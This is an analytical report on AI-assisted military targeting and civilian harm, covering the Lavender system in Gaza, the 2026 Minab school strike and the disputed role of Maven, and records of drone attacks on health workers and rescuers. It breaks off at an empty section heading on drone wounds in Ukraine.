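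An officer called A. gave the example of one Hamas member at home with ten civilians. If 100 strikes each hit a home with the target and ten other people inside, nobody survives, and one target in ten is wrong, the strikes would kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. The civilians would be 10 men the software flagged by mistake, 100 people at home with them, and 900 people at home with militants. Perfect identification would prevent 110 of the civilian deaths, or 11 percent, provided the army did not bomb other people instead.

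The other 900 deaths depend on how many civilian deaths the army permits per attack and where it attacks. With a limit of five, the army could not have attacked any of these houses while everyone was home. B. complained of this when the real limit fell to five. If the army had attacked the same 90 militants away from home, with one bystander near each, 90 civilians would have died instead of 900. The law does not forbid attacking a fighter in his house, as Human Rights Watch explains, but the rules on proportionality and precautions still apply.

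People set the limit and chose the homes, but software made those choices easier to act on. Linking each person to a family house was simple to automate, so the home became the most convenient place to strike. A list of tens of thousands also made it practical to target junior members, whom the army had not previously attacked in this way. "Because of the system, the targets never end," said another officer, C., who explained that if an attack fell through, they moved on to the next one.

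Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, goes further and argues that AI gave Israel's leaders the means to carry out their intent. He cites a newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war, at which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu reportedly answered that he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. In Daniel's view, AI removed the shortage of targets and gave each strike a separate legal file. But a government that wanted buildings brought down regardless of targets might have bombed as heavily with older lists or none, so the exchange is clearer evidence of a demand for more strikes than of how many deaths the software added.

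The deadliest single strikes in the investigation were the least connected to Lavender. One officer said the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander, in the Bureij refugee camp on 17 October 2023. A resident recalled about 50 bodies and 200 wounded on the first day, and people dug in the rubble for five days. Analysts still investigated senior commanders like Nofal individually. They seem to have identified him correctly, but they knew only roughly where he was.

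### Police, rescuers and medical staff

The officers said Lavender flagged police and civil defence workers, who were outside the armed wings. Some had communication patterns like those of known militants. When officers lowered the threshold, B. said, the system began producing "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". He thought it a shame to waste bombs on them, because they helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers.

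A person who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used records of employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers, as examples of Hamas operatives. An algorithm trained on these records would treat resemblance to a civil defence worker as evidence of militancy. The same person warned that this also made Lavender more likely to select other civilians. The army's accuracy check might have missed the mistake if the staff doing it also counted ministry employees as affiliated with Hamas.

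The law specifically protects civil defence workers, and police officers are generally civilians unless their force is part of the armed forces or they take a direct part in the fighting. The testimony is therefore evidence that the system put protected people on a target list, but it does not establish how many, or whether the army killed any of them because of their scores.

The published accounts contain no such testimony about doctors, nurses or ambulance crews. They could plausibly have scored high, since a surgeon who treats fighters may have their numbers in his phone, and an ambulance driver may spend hours near police officers and rescuers whom the system already counted as militants. This is speculation, and a strike that killed a doctor at home is not evidence that she had scored high. She may have lived one floor above a man on the list, in which case she would have appeared in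 his target file, if at all, as one of the permitted deaths.

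## What investigations found about the strike on the Minab school in Iran

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The testimony about Lavender concerns thousands of names that outsiders cannot check, but in Minab the building, the weapon and the probable mistake are known. The role of AI is much less clear, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry and most of what is known about the software comes from unnamed officials.

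### A school beside a naval base

The school building used to be part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces separate from the regular army. A fence went up between 2013 and 2016 and the building became a school, according to TribLive. The compound next door remained a military site. The pupils' fathers included labourers, teachers and military personnel, according to *The children of Minab* (2026), an account of the victims by the campaign group Femena.

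The United States could lawfully attack the compound, provided it took precautions and the expected harm to the school was not excessive. But the Washington Post, cited by ProPublica, reported that the school was itself on a US target list and "may have been mistaken for a military site"; the missiles that killed the children did not stray from the base.

### An old file and a missed note

An analyst noted in 2019 that the Minab building was a school, but the note was in a system that did not connect to the target file, and the people preparing the strike missed it. US planners draw on databases of foreign military installations that the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees. One of these, MIDB, is ageing, and the agency is behind schedule in replacing it with MARS. The Decoder describes the missed note and the old databases, based on reporting by the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg. When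 Bloomberg asked about the databases, an agency spokesperson did not address their flaws but described its analysts' work as thorough.

If this account is right, someone in the US military or its intelligence agencies had known for more than six years that the building was a school. The file was probably accurate when first written, and became wrong when the fence was built.

Planners turn such a file into a target package, which sets out what the target is, why attacking it is lawful, where the weapon should land and how many civilians might die. The software seems to have worked as intended at this stage. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that the military repeatedly ignored them for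 "expediency".

A United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. The leaks from the US inquiry do not emphasise this detail, but the two explanations are compatible. An old file could have made the building look like part of a base, and a report about a commander could have made a strike seem urgent. The two problems would require different remedies, since updating the map would not correct a false report about who was inside.

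### The missiles and the rescue

Munitions experts identified the weapon in a video of the attack as a Tomahawk cruise missile. One of them told CBS News that Iran, Israel and the Gulf states have no Tomahawks. President Trump first blamed Iran for the bombing and later suggested that Iran had such missiles. A Tomahawk flies to a place that people choose in advance, so nothing about the weapon suggests that it selected its own target, and if AI was involved, it was in decision support.

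Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, counts at least two missiles and says they hit the school and an adjacent pharmacy. Just Security, a law and policy site, describes three missiles in quick succession and says between 170 and 264 pupils were present. Other accounts place a second strike about three hours after the first and call the attack a double-tap strike. The published accounts do not settle the timing, which matters because missiles landing moments apart are a normal way to destroy a building, while a strike three hours later would have hit a site full of rescuers and parents.

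A person quoted in Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) said that a delay in getting the children out was fatal and that most of the principals and teachers who stayed to help them were killed. The person added that nobody had expected an attack on a school inside the city.

Airwars counts at least 95 wounded, and Femena 96. Little is publicly known about where they were treated, what injuries they had or how many died later. Explosions usually wound more people than they kill. Here the reported deaths outnumber the wounded, which suggests that the building collapsed on the people inside, although the counts may leave out children with minor injuries. The attack also damaged a medical supplier. The Minab prosecutor's list of the dead includes a pharmacy technician, so the strike on the school also counts as an attack on health care under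 the broad definition used for incident records.

### The number of dead

The UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), a newsletter article on its findings. Fifteen of the children were six years old. If all 123 were pupils, the attack killed between 47 and 72 percent of the pupils in the school, depending on which attendance figure is right.

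Other counts differ, especially those from the first weeks, when an internet blackout made checking difficult.

| Source of the count | Dead | Details |
|---|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission, in Shalev | 157 | 123 children |
| Airwars, October 2026 | At least 157 | At least 95 wounded |
| Minab's prosecutor, in Shalev | 156 | 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician |
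| Iranian authorities, in Amnesty International | 168 | At least 110 schoolchildren, by an announcement on 3 March |
| Iranian state media, in The New Arab | 182 | 168 children and 14 teachers |

Some of the official figures do not add up. The 3 March announcement gave a total of at least 110 schoolchildren but listed 66 boys and 54 girls, which makes 120. The prosecutor's list contains 155 people, and some accounts say that the remaining death was an unborn child. The figure of 182 may have arisen because someone mistook 168, the total that Iranian authorities gave elsewhere, for the number of children. The counts of 156 and 157 are the most reliable, since the prosecutor and the UN mission arrived at nearly the same number and Airwars agrees with the mission.

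### An inquiry without a published result

The US military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had concluded that US forces hit the school, which matched the newspaper's own analysis of satellite images and videos. Two days later, the Pentagon raised the inquiry to a higher level, according to Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon elevates investigation into Iran school strike* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that a general from outside Central Command would lead it and that it would take "as long as necessary".

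CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had also delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike (cited in The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). By then, investigators had interviewed service members who were involved. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not published them by late October.

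The closest thing to an official admission came in May, when Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command said that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the IRGC base. That wording puts American missiles in the area but does not establish that one of them hit the school, or why.

### Competing accounts of AI's part

In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common but sometimes devastating human mistake. The newspaper reported that Claude, the language model then connected to Maven, worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but did not create targets directly. A week later, former military officials and others familiar with the operation gave the news site Semafor a similar account, blaming people who had overlooked clear signs that the building was a school,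 according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026).

In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for software. Officials with knowledge of the unreleased inquiry told Bloomberg that the strike resulted from outdated intelligence, deep cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and overreliance on Maven. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir, Maven's main contractor, denies responsibility for the data.

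These accounts conflict less than they seem to. An officer who accepts a wrong record because it appears on Maven's screen has both made a human error and relied too much on Maven. "Recommended" could mean that Maven took the site from an existing database and proposed a weapon for it, or that its image-recognition software labelled the building as military. The outdated file fits the first possibility better, and there is no public evidence for the second.

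The sources also have their own interests. Officials who want to expand Maven have a reason to blame individuals, while officers under investigation have a reason to blame the software or the staff cuts. Bloomberg's sources spoke after the inquiry had gathered more evidence, but without its records, outsiders cannot check how much weight it gave to each cause.

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said on 23 October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. A human almost certainly did, but this explains little about the strike, since a person approves every target in Maven. What the approving officer saw on the screen matters more, including whether it showed the record's age and the alert to check it again.

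### The UN mission's finding

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on the Islamic Republic of Iran is a panel of experts that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022. Its report of 14 September 2026 (A/HRC/63/61) concludes that there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Shalev, the mission wrote to the US government three times and received no reply.

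"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction, but it is enough to justify an investigation. The report is not legally binding, but prosecutors could later use its findings, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News.

The mission found that the school was the intended point of impact, and rejected the explanations that a missile had gone astray or that damage had spread from the attack on the base. It called the building a clearly identifiable civilian object and found no evidence of military use. It concluded that the United States had acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness", as quoted in *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com. In the mission's view, US forces knew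 there was a substantial risk that the building was civilian and struck it anyway.

The mission found that US forces meant to hit the building, but it did not find that they knew it was full of children. Headlines saying that the United States intentionally targeted a school can therefore mislead. In June, Trump said that "nobody" had purposefully attacked a girls' school. Even if that is true, the mission's conclusion would still stand, because recklessness does not require an intent to attack a school.

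Recklessness may not be enough for a conviction. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so a prosecutor there might need to prove more than the mission did. If CNN's sources are right about the alerts, they are important evidence of what officers knew. An officer who saw a warning to check an old record and went ahead knew of the risk, whereas one who never learned that the record was old may have been negligent. If the software logged who dismissed the alerts, those logs could help establish which of these happened.

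The mission reached a similar conclusion about an attack the same day on a sports hall and homes in the city of Lamerd, which killed 22 civilians. US Central Command denies carrying it out. Nobody has publicly linked that strike to AI.

White House spokesperson Anna Kelly dismissed the mission's report, accusing the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades" and saying that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the United States had withdrawn from the council. In the reported responses, neither the White House nor the State Department disputed a particular fact about the school. The council discussed the report on 21 September, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026).

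Human Rights Watch (2026) had argued more narrowly in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Such a failure is easier to establish than a war crime because it depends on what the military could have checked rather than what any officer knew.

### Cuts to the staff who protect civilians

After a series of deadly strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan, Congress passed a law in 2019 directing the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties. The Biden administration then created an initiative that placed specialists beside commanders. The specialists checked that targets were military, reported where civilians were concentrated, suggested smaller or more precise weapons, and helped write "no-strike" lists that included schools, according to Michigan Public (2026).

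Hegseth cut these teams by about 90 percent soon after taking office. A US official told NPR (2026) in March that Central Command, which was running the war, had only one person left working on reducing civilian casualties. The initiative's headquarters, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, and still had about nine in July 2026, according to The Intercept (2026). Wes Bryant, a senior adviser in the programme who lost his job, told ProPublica that the military had finally been getting serious about reform. Senators said the cuts had "robbed military commands of crucial resources" in a letter quoted in WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*.

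NPR cautioned that it could not say the strike was a direct result of the cuts. A full team might also have missed the school, particularly if nobody showed it the file or if it used the same database. But the team's job was to check whether a target was really military and whether a school belonged on the no-strike list, so the cuts removed people who might have found the mistake. That makes the cuts a more plausible contributing cause than most of what has been claimed about algorithms.

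### Whether the strike would have happened without AI

The strike might well have happened without Maven. In May 1999, long before Maven existed, US forces mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had relied on databases that still listed the embassy at its former address. The Minab file would have been just as wrong if it had been kept on paper, and an IRGC naval base was an obvious target for the first day of the war.

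AI could still have made the strike more likely by increasing the number of targets. The school was one of more than 1,000 targets on the first day, about ten times as many as CSIS thinks would have been possible before Maven. If planners could have handled only 100, they would have had to leave most of the list for later. They would probably have kept the base, but might not have assigned missiles to a separate building at its edge. Even a day's delay could have mattered, because schools tend to close once bombing begins. In this scenario, the software contributes to the deaths by allowing planners to strike the whole list at once, including targets listed by mistake, even though the software itself misidentifies nothing.

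A slower review would have helped only if it had brought in new information, because a second officer rereading the file for half an hour would have found the same wrong entry. Comparing the file with a recent satellite image, a public map or the 2019 note would very likely have exposed the error, since Semafor's sources and the UN mission both describe a building that was recognisably a school.

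If each comparison took 10 minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. That is about a month of working days for one person, but other analysts could have shared the task with Central Command's single specialist. A military preparing for a war could easily find the time, so it is hard to argue that checking was impractical.

CNN's account of the alerts also weakens any claim that nobody could have known. Its sources said the military ignored the alerts for the sake of expediency, which sounds more like a decision than inattention. A possible defence is that, if most of the files were old, the alert would have appeared so often that users stopped noticing it, a common problem with alarms, including those in hospitals.

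### Changes since the strike

Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon has announced an initiative for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Some targeting experts want software to compare target files automatically with public services such as Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person.

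Software is well suited to catching errors like the one at Minab, because it can easily compare thousands of old records with recent maps, a tedious job for people. An analyst could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes. If the software had flagged 5 percent of the 13,000 targets that the United States struck in Iran, analysts would have had 650 files to examine over 38 days, or about 17 a day.

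However, the check would be only as reliable as the information it used. A public map is likely to show a school that has been open for a decade, but it may not show a clinic that moved into a basement last week. Software that used only the military's own databases could repeat their mistakes. The existing platform's alerts were also automatic checks, and people overrode them. A rule that blocks a strike until a named officer has resolved the mismatch would be stronger than another on-screen warning, but it is unclear from the published descriptions whether Central Command has adopted one.

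The Intercept reports that the Pentagon is developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments of civilian harm and has scrapped a database of civilian harm records. The assistant could help nine people do more of the work that 40 used to do. But investigators need past records to see whether the same kind of mistake keeps happening, and without them they would find it harder to tell whether the new AI checks have reduced strikes on schools and clinics.

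## What incident records show about drone attacks on health care and rescuers

Two large records of attacks on health care kept outside the military give very different totals for 2025. The World Health Organization (WHO) counted 1,385 attacks in 19 countries. *Care in the Crosshairs* (2026), the annual report of the Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition, a group of more than 40 health and human rights organisations, lists 2,546 incidents in 33 countries and 455 health workers killed. These data can show that drones are hitting more clinics and ambulances, but neither organisation records whether AI had a part in an attack, such as by guiding the drone or helping to choose the target.

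### How the two databases work

WHO's country offices gather reports from health organisations working in emergencies and grade how certain each report is. Because aid workers can report in confidence, WHO probably learns of some arrests and kidnappings that never reach the news. But it publishes only the country where an attack happened, so outsiders struggle to match its entries with their own records.

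The Coalition's data comes from Insecurity Insight, a research group that combines news reports with incidents from aid agencies, human rights groups and other databases. AI tools trained on ten years of records search for likely cases in English, French and Arabic. Staff check whether the source is trustworthy and the account plausible, and decide what to include. They give each event one number, however many people died in it, and record who did what to whom, where, when and with what weapon.

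The Coalition uses WHO's broad definition of an attack, which includes threats and obstruction, but counts only acts by parties to an armed conflict, while WHO also covers other emergencies. The Coalition's total is still larger, apparently because Insecurity Insight searches more widely. The two totals differ most in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Palestinian territories, Myanmar, Sudan and Yemen. In Gaza, the Coalition also counts violence close to a health facility, since fighting on the few main roads can block ambulances.

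A comparison of the 2017 data found that only 12.9 percent of incidents appeared in both databases. For example, if two independent searches each found 100 incidents and had 13 in common, each would be finding about one incident in eight, and the true total would be about 770. The real searches use different channels, which reduces the overlap, so this method probably overestimates the total. Even so, both organisations must be missing many attacks.

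Counts of health workers killed also keep rising for years, because early reports of a strike often omit the victims' professions. By May 2025, Insecurity Insight had found 617 health workers killed in Gaza during 2024, and a year later its count for 2024 was 757. The count of 455 for 2025 will probably rise too. It includes people killed at home or on the way to work, so attackers did not necessarily target all 455 for their profession.

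UN News' *An attack on healthcare every six hours* (2026) reports that WHO recorded more than 900 attacks, at least 900 deaths and more than 1,400 injuries in 2026 up to mid-August. Another UN News report five days later, republished as allAfrica's *Aid Workers Under Fire As Drones Reshape Warfare* (2026), put WHO's count for the year at 639 attacks. The lower figure may be older, because at four attacks a day the total would have passed 639 in early June. Since 2018 WHO has recorded more than 10,400 attacks and about 5,700 deaths, or roughly one death for every two attacks, compared with about one death per attack in 2026. Either the attacks have become deadlier, or WHO has become more likely to hear of the deadly ones.

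### What the drone figures measure

Drones delivered explosives in 410 of the incidents the Coalition recorded in 2025, 43 percent more than in 2024. The table also uses 2024 figures from *A Decade of Failure* (Amon and Haar, 2026), an article by the Coalition's two chairs.

| Incidents with drone-delivered explosives | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 286 | 410 |
| Ukraine | 137 or 127 | 296 |
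| Sudan | 3 | 24 |
| Health facilities damaged or destroyed | 148 | 246 occasions |
| Health workers killed | At least 59 | 37 |
| Health workers injured | Not given | 124 |
| Share of all explosive-weapon incidents affecting health care | 16% | 34% |

The Safeguarding Health in Conflict Coalition's global report gives 137 incidents for Ukraine in 2024, but its separately published chapter, *Ukraine* (2026), gives 127. The difference may be due to Insecurity Insight's continuous revision of its data. On either figure, the number of incidents more than doubled in a year.

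Drone incidents increased by more in Ukraine than they did worldwide. If Ukraine's 2024 count was 137, drone incidents in all other countries combined fell from 149 to 114, although Sudan's rose by 21. The Coalition attributes the fall in its total for incidents of all kinds mainly to the ceasefire in Gaza, which probably also explains much of the fall in drone incidents outside Ukraine. It links over 70 percent of the year's drone incidents to Russian forces, and over three quarters of those in Sudan to the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army.

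The jump from 16 to 34 percent also overstates the increase in drone incidents, because the percentages imply that the total number of explosive-weapon incidents fell from about 1,790 in 2024 to about 1,210 in 2025. If the total had stayed at its 2024 level, the drone incidents recorded in 2025 would have made up 23 percent of it.

Deaths fell while damage to buildings rose. Drone attacks killed about 21 health workers per 100 incidents in 2024 and 9 in 2025, possibly because more of the 2025 incidents involved the small munitions common in Ukraine. The gap may narrow if more of the 2025 victims are later identified as health workers.

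Comparisons between countries are less reliable. Researchers in government-held Ukraine can document attacks without fear of reprisal, while health workers in Sudan risk their safety by reporting them. McAvoy and colleagues reviewed six conflicts (Congo, Gaza, Iran, Lebanon, Sudan and Ukraine) and found that drones had become the largest cause of civilian deaths in several places. The UN's humanitarian office attributes 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in the first four months of 2026 to armed drones, according to allAfrica. Given that share and the risks of reporting, the 24 incidents recorded in Sudan are probably a severe undercount.

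The 410 incidents also appear to exclude attacks by drones that fire bullets, because the category covers explosives. Amon and Haar report that Israeli forces increased their use of such drones near health facilities and ambulances in Gaza. A single soldier can launch and operate a small armed quadcopter, according to Syed et al. (2026).

In Ukraine, most of the drones in the Coalition's records were short-range models, and nearly a fifth of these gave the operator a live first-person view. The records also include the Molniya, which can carry terminal guidance, and long-range Shahed drones, which usually fly to coordinates chosen beforehand. Some of the 296 incidents may therefore have involved AI, but entries that name only the weapon don't show how many. In the cases investigators have described most fully, people steered the drones and could see what they were about to hit.

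### Strikes on people who come to help

Double-tap strikes predate small attack drones. The White Helmets, Syria's volunteer rescue service, reported on attacks against their members in *People need me* (2025). The report describes aircraft that repeatedly struck volunteers after they had reached a bombed site. Later in the war, attackers also used guided weapons with help from drones. The organisation concludes that the second strikes were probably intentional, and that they slowed later rescues by making every response more dangerous.

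In Gaza, +972 Magazine's *'Double tap' airstrikes* reported that the Israeli army had made double-tap strikes standard procedure, based on five Israeli security sources, witnesses and dozens of cases. In one case, 35-year-old Hala Arafat died trapped under her family's house, where drones fired for eight hours at anyone who approached. The Israeli military told reporters for The World's *Israeli double tap strikes in Gaza and Lebanon* (2024) that it targets only militants, but did not comment on the specific cases they raised. Physicians for Human Rights' *Health Care Under Attack* (May 2026) reported that sequential strikes in Lebanon had recently killed at least 18 first responders.

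Under heavy bombardment, investigators may not be able to tell a double tap from an unrelated strike nearby. Airwars has repeatedly had this problem in Gaza. Early in the war, Israel struck about 429 targets a day in an area of 365 square kilometres. If those strikes had fallen at random places and times, roughly two or three a day would still have landed within 200 metres of an earlier one and less than an hour after it. Real strikes cluster in certain districts, which would make such coincidences more common. Airwars nevertheless identified cases that appeared to target rescue efforts, and its page on the subject lists 23 incidents.

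Investigators can therefore seldom establish intent from timing alone. They also need to know what the attacker could see, and in Ukraine's Kherson region the attackers published their own drone footage.

### The Kherson drone campaign

Ukrainian forces retook the city of Kherson in November 2022, and the Russian army withdrew across the Dnipro River. Since mid-2024, Russian drone units on the far bank have attacked civilians on the Ukrainian side almost daily. *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, documents attacks in the city and 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of river. The UN Human Rights Council set up the Commission, which interviewed 91 people and established where 124 videos were filmed. Ukraine's prosecutor general counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured between June 2024 and 10 March 2025.

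Most of the drones were commercial quadcopters that soldiers had adapted to drop explosives and return for reuse. Pilots watched the target through the drone's camera and chose when to release the munition. Sometimes they waited for a car to stop and the passengers to open the doors, which probably made the blast more lethal. Most attacks took place in daylight, and in the incidents the Commission investigated there were no soldiers or military equipment at the scene.

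Russian Telegram channels posted the footage, often with music, and announced a "red zone" in which any vehicle would be a target. One channel had more than 50,000 followers. Human Rights Watch's *Hunted From Above* (2025) explains that these posts were not lawful warnings, because civilians who stay in an area remain protected. Human Rights Watch interviewed 59 people, analysed 83 of the videos and documented at least 45 apparently deliberate strikes on civilians or civilian objects in two parts of the city.

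Its researchers also spoke to six ambulance workers about five attacks between August and October 2024, which killed a doctor and injured eight other staff. In three of the attacks, the crews were answering calls from people whom drones had already wounded.

One of these calls came on the evening of 28 October from Antonivka, a suburb on the river. The driver, Volodymyr Pavlyuk, used a torch to light the way to two injured people, then went to fetch the stretcher. A drone dropped a munition beside the ambulance, killing the doctor, Serhiy Kuchirenko, and wounding the medical assistant, Viktoria Zhogha. Pavlyuk, who had concussion, loaded his colleagues and the patients into the vehicle and drove off with a punctured tyre.

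A Russian channel posted two thermal-camera clips of the incident. The first appears to show the earlier strike, with a person lying on the ground afterwards. In the second, a drone returns to the same spot and hovers above the ambulance while at least five people move around it, and then a munition falls towards them. The footage is much stronger evidence of a double tap than two explosions close together would be, because it shows what the pilot saw before the second strike.

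Drones also attacked the regional cancer hospital. They hit patients' cars, two generators and, in November 2024, two parked ambulances, which burned out. Suppliers stopped delivering medicine and food, so the hospital sent its own two cars to collect them. Staff set up an emergency operating room on the first floor for patients wounded on their way to treatment.

Rescue crews changed how they worked because of drones. Mykola, a rescuer with the state emergency service, told Human Rights Watch that his team asks the military about drones before setting out, but that one can still appear within five minutes of their arrival. He estimated that drones followed their vehicles on about half of their missions. These precautions take time that a badly injured person may not have. In the village of Poniativka, a woman told the Commission that her 54-year-old husband had bled to death in her arms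 while she pressed a T-shirt to the wound. The danger from drones had delayed the ambulance. A database of attacks on health care could easily omit his death, since no one attacked a medical worker or vehicle.

The Coalition recorded at least 110 attacks on emergency medical services across Ukraine in 2025, up from 81. The attacks killed two first responders, injured 51 and damaged or destroyed at least 114 ambulances.

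The Commission concluded that Russian forces had committed war crimes and the crime against humanity of murder, and that their primary purpose was to spread terror. It added that the campaign might also amount to forcible transfer because it drove thousands of people away. Antonivka's population fell from 4,570 to 2,300 between May and December 2024. Russia did not answer the Commission's questions. It alleges that Ukrainian drones have attacked civilians in the same province, but the Commission could not check this without Russian cooperation.

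Later in 2025 the Commission found similar attacks in Dnipropetrovsk and Mykolaiv provinces, according to the United Nations (2025). Euromaidan Press (2025) reports that the Commission's fuller account drew on 247 geolocated incidents and 226 interviews, and that its finding of crimes against humanity covers short-range but not long-range drones. The campaign continued that October, and Human Rights Watch's *Russian Forces Deliberately Attack UN Aid Convoy* (2025) describes strikes on ambulance teams and aid workers. In September 2026, local officials told ABC News that Russian attacks of all kinds were killing or injuring about 20 people a day (*The basement saved me*, 2026).

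None of the Kherson investigations found that software had chosen the victims. The footage shows remotely piloted drones, and it is useful as evidence of intent because a person was watching.

### Whether precise weapons make attacks more deliberate

Uliana Poltavets of Physicians for Human Rights argues that operators use the precision of drones to kill medical staff and drive patients away from care. The attacks in Kherson support this view. In Meduza's *Hunted in Kherson* (2025), Belkis Wille of Human Rights Watch calls a strike deliberate when the operator recognises a civilian and attacks anyway, and reckless when the operator suspects a military target but doesn't take the steps needed to verify it. By this definition, a strike is clearly deliberate when the pilot hovers over a marked ambulance before releasing a grenade.

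It is less certain that this applies to all 410 incidents. The Coalition says that some were direct attacks on hospitals, while others were part of wider assaults on towns. It cautions that the location of an attack is often weak evidence of the motive. Of the 87 health workers killed in Ukraine in 2025 by weapons of all kinds, at least 67 were military medics, many of them on the front line. Military medics are also legally protected, but a pilot may not be able to tell them from the soldiers nearby.

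More precise weapons can also raise the share of attacks that are deliberate, even if the number of deliberate attacks stays the same. Suppose an army's artillery hits medical sites 50 times by accident and 10 times on purpose. If the army switches to drones and only the accidental hits fall, to 10, the deliberate share rises from a sixth to half. In Kherson, however, drones probably increased the number of deliberate attacks as well, because a gun crew across a river could not have followed one ambulance through the streets. Drone cameras also make intent easier to prove, because an artillery commander can say that a shell missed, but a drone pilot whose own unit posted the video cannot easily say the same.

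### Whether AI guidance will add to the attacks

In January 2025, Insecurity Insight predicted that drone incidents affecting aid work would become more common as components became easier to buy, according to IPS's *Armed Drone Attacks on Humanitarian Aid Efforts Put Future at Risk* (2025). The Coalition's count of incidents affecting health care rose that year. Most of the attacks that investigators have described required only cheap drones and willing pilots, not AI.

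Terminal guidance could still add to attacks on health care, since it can steer a jammed drone to an ambulance as easily as to a tank. In a hypothetical case where pilots aimed 100 drones at ambulances and jamming stopped 60, software that got a third of the jammed drones to their targets would raise the number of hits from 40 to 60. The effect would depend on the type of drone. Steering software helps a drone that dives into its target, but does much less for the quadcopters in Kherson, which hover overhead and drop a munition.

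The example covers only deliberate attacks. McAvoy and colleagues also point to harm from operational error and from persistent weaknesses in how a force plans attacks, which AI could reduce or make worse.

Even if AI had caused a rise in attacks, the existing databases could not confirm it. An increase in hits on ambulances fitted with jammers might come from guidance software, but also from drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable. Insecurity Insight could add a field for how the drone was guided, with separate entries for manual steering, terminal guidance and autonomous target selection. Most entries would probably read "unknown", since news reports rarely describe a drone's electronics. A few hundred cases in which investigators had examined the wreckage would be more useful than thousands of cases without that evidence.

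### Ten years of Resolution 2286

On 3 October 2015 a crewed American AC-130 gunship attacked a trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), killing 42 people, including 14 MSF staff. This attack and others in Syria and Yemen put the protection of medical care on governments' agenda, according to MSF's *Medical Care in the Crosshairs* (2026). On 3 May 2016 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2286. It condemned attacks on medical staff and facilities, demanded that warring parties obey the law, and called on states to investigate violations, prosecute those responsible and reform military doctrine and training.

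Amon and Haar conclude that the resolution has had little effect on attackers' behaviour. The incident totals are weak evidence for this, because the wars have changed and Insecurity Insight has become better at finding reports. The two databases also show opposite trends between 2022 and 2024, with the Coalition's count rising by 62 percent and WHO's falling by 7 percent.

According to the Coalition, no state has reported on the specific steps it has taken to carry out the 2016 resolution. Altaf Musani, WHO's director for humanitarian and disaster management, said in August 2026 that of the more than 10,000 attacks WHO had verified, "not a single one has entered the accountability system", UN News reported. WHO has no mandate to prosecute anyone.

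Lack of evidence cannot explain all of this. In Kherson, the Commission has videos from the attacking drones, has confirmed that the Russian formations named in the posts operate there, and has identified some of their commanders. Human Rights Watch wants armed forces to keep flight logs for every drone and let investigators see them, which would help when no one posts a video.

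## What clinical and population studies show about injury, death and access to care

Databases of attacks on health care count incidents, so they miss most people injured by drones and bombs, and nearly everyone who later dies for lack of treatment. Hospital studies describe the wounds of people who reach a doctor, while population studies estimate how many people died, including those who never reached a doctor. Neither kind of study normally records how the attacker chose the target.

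### Drone wounds in Ukraine

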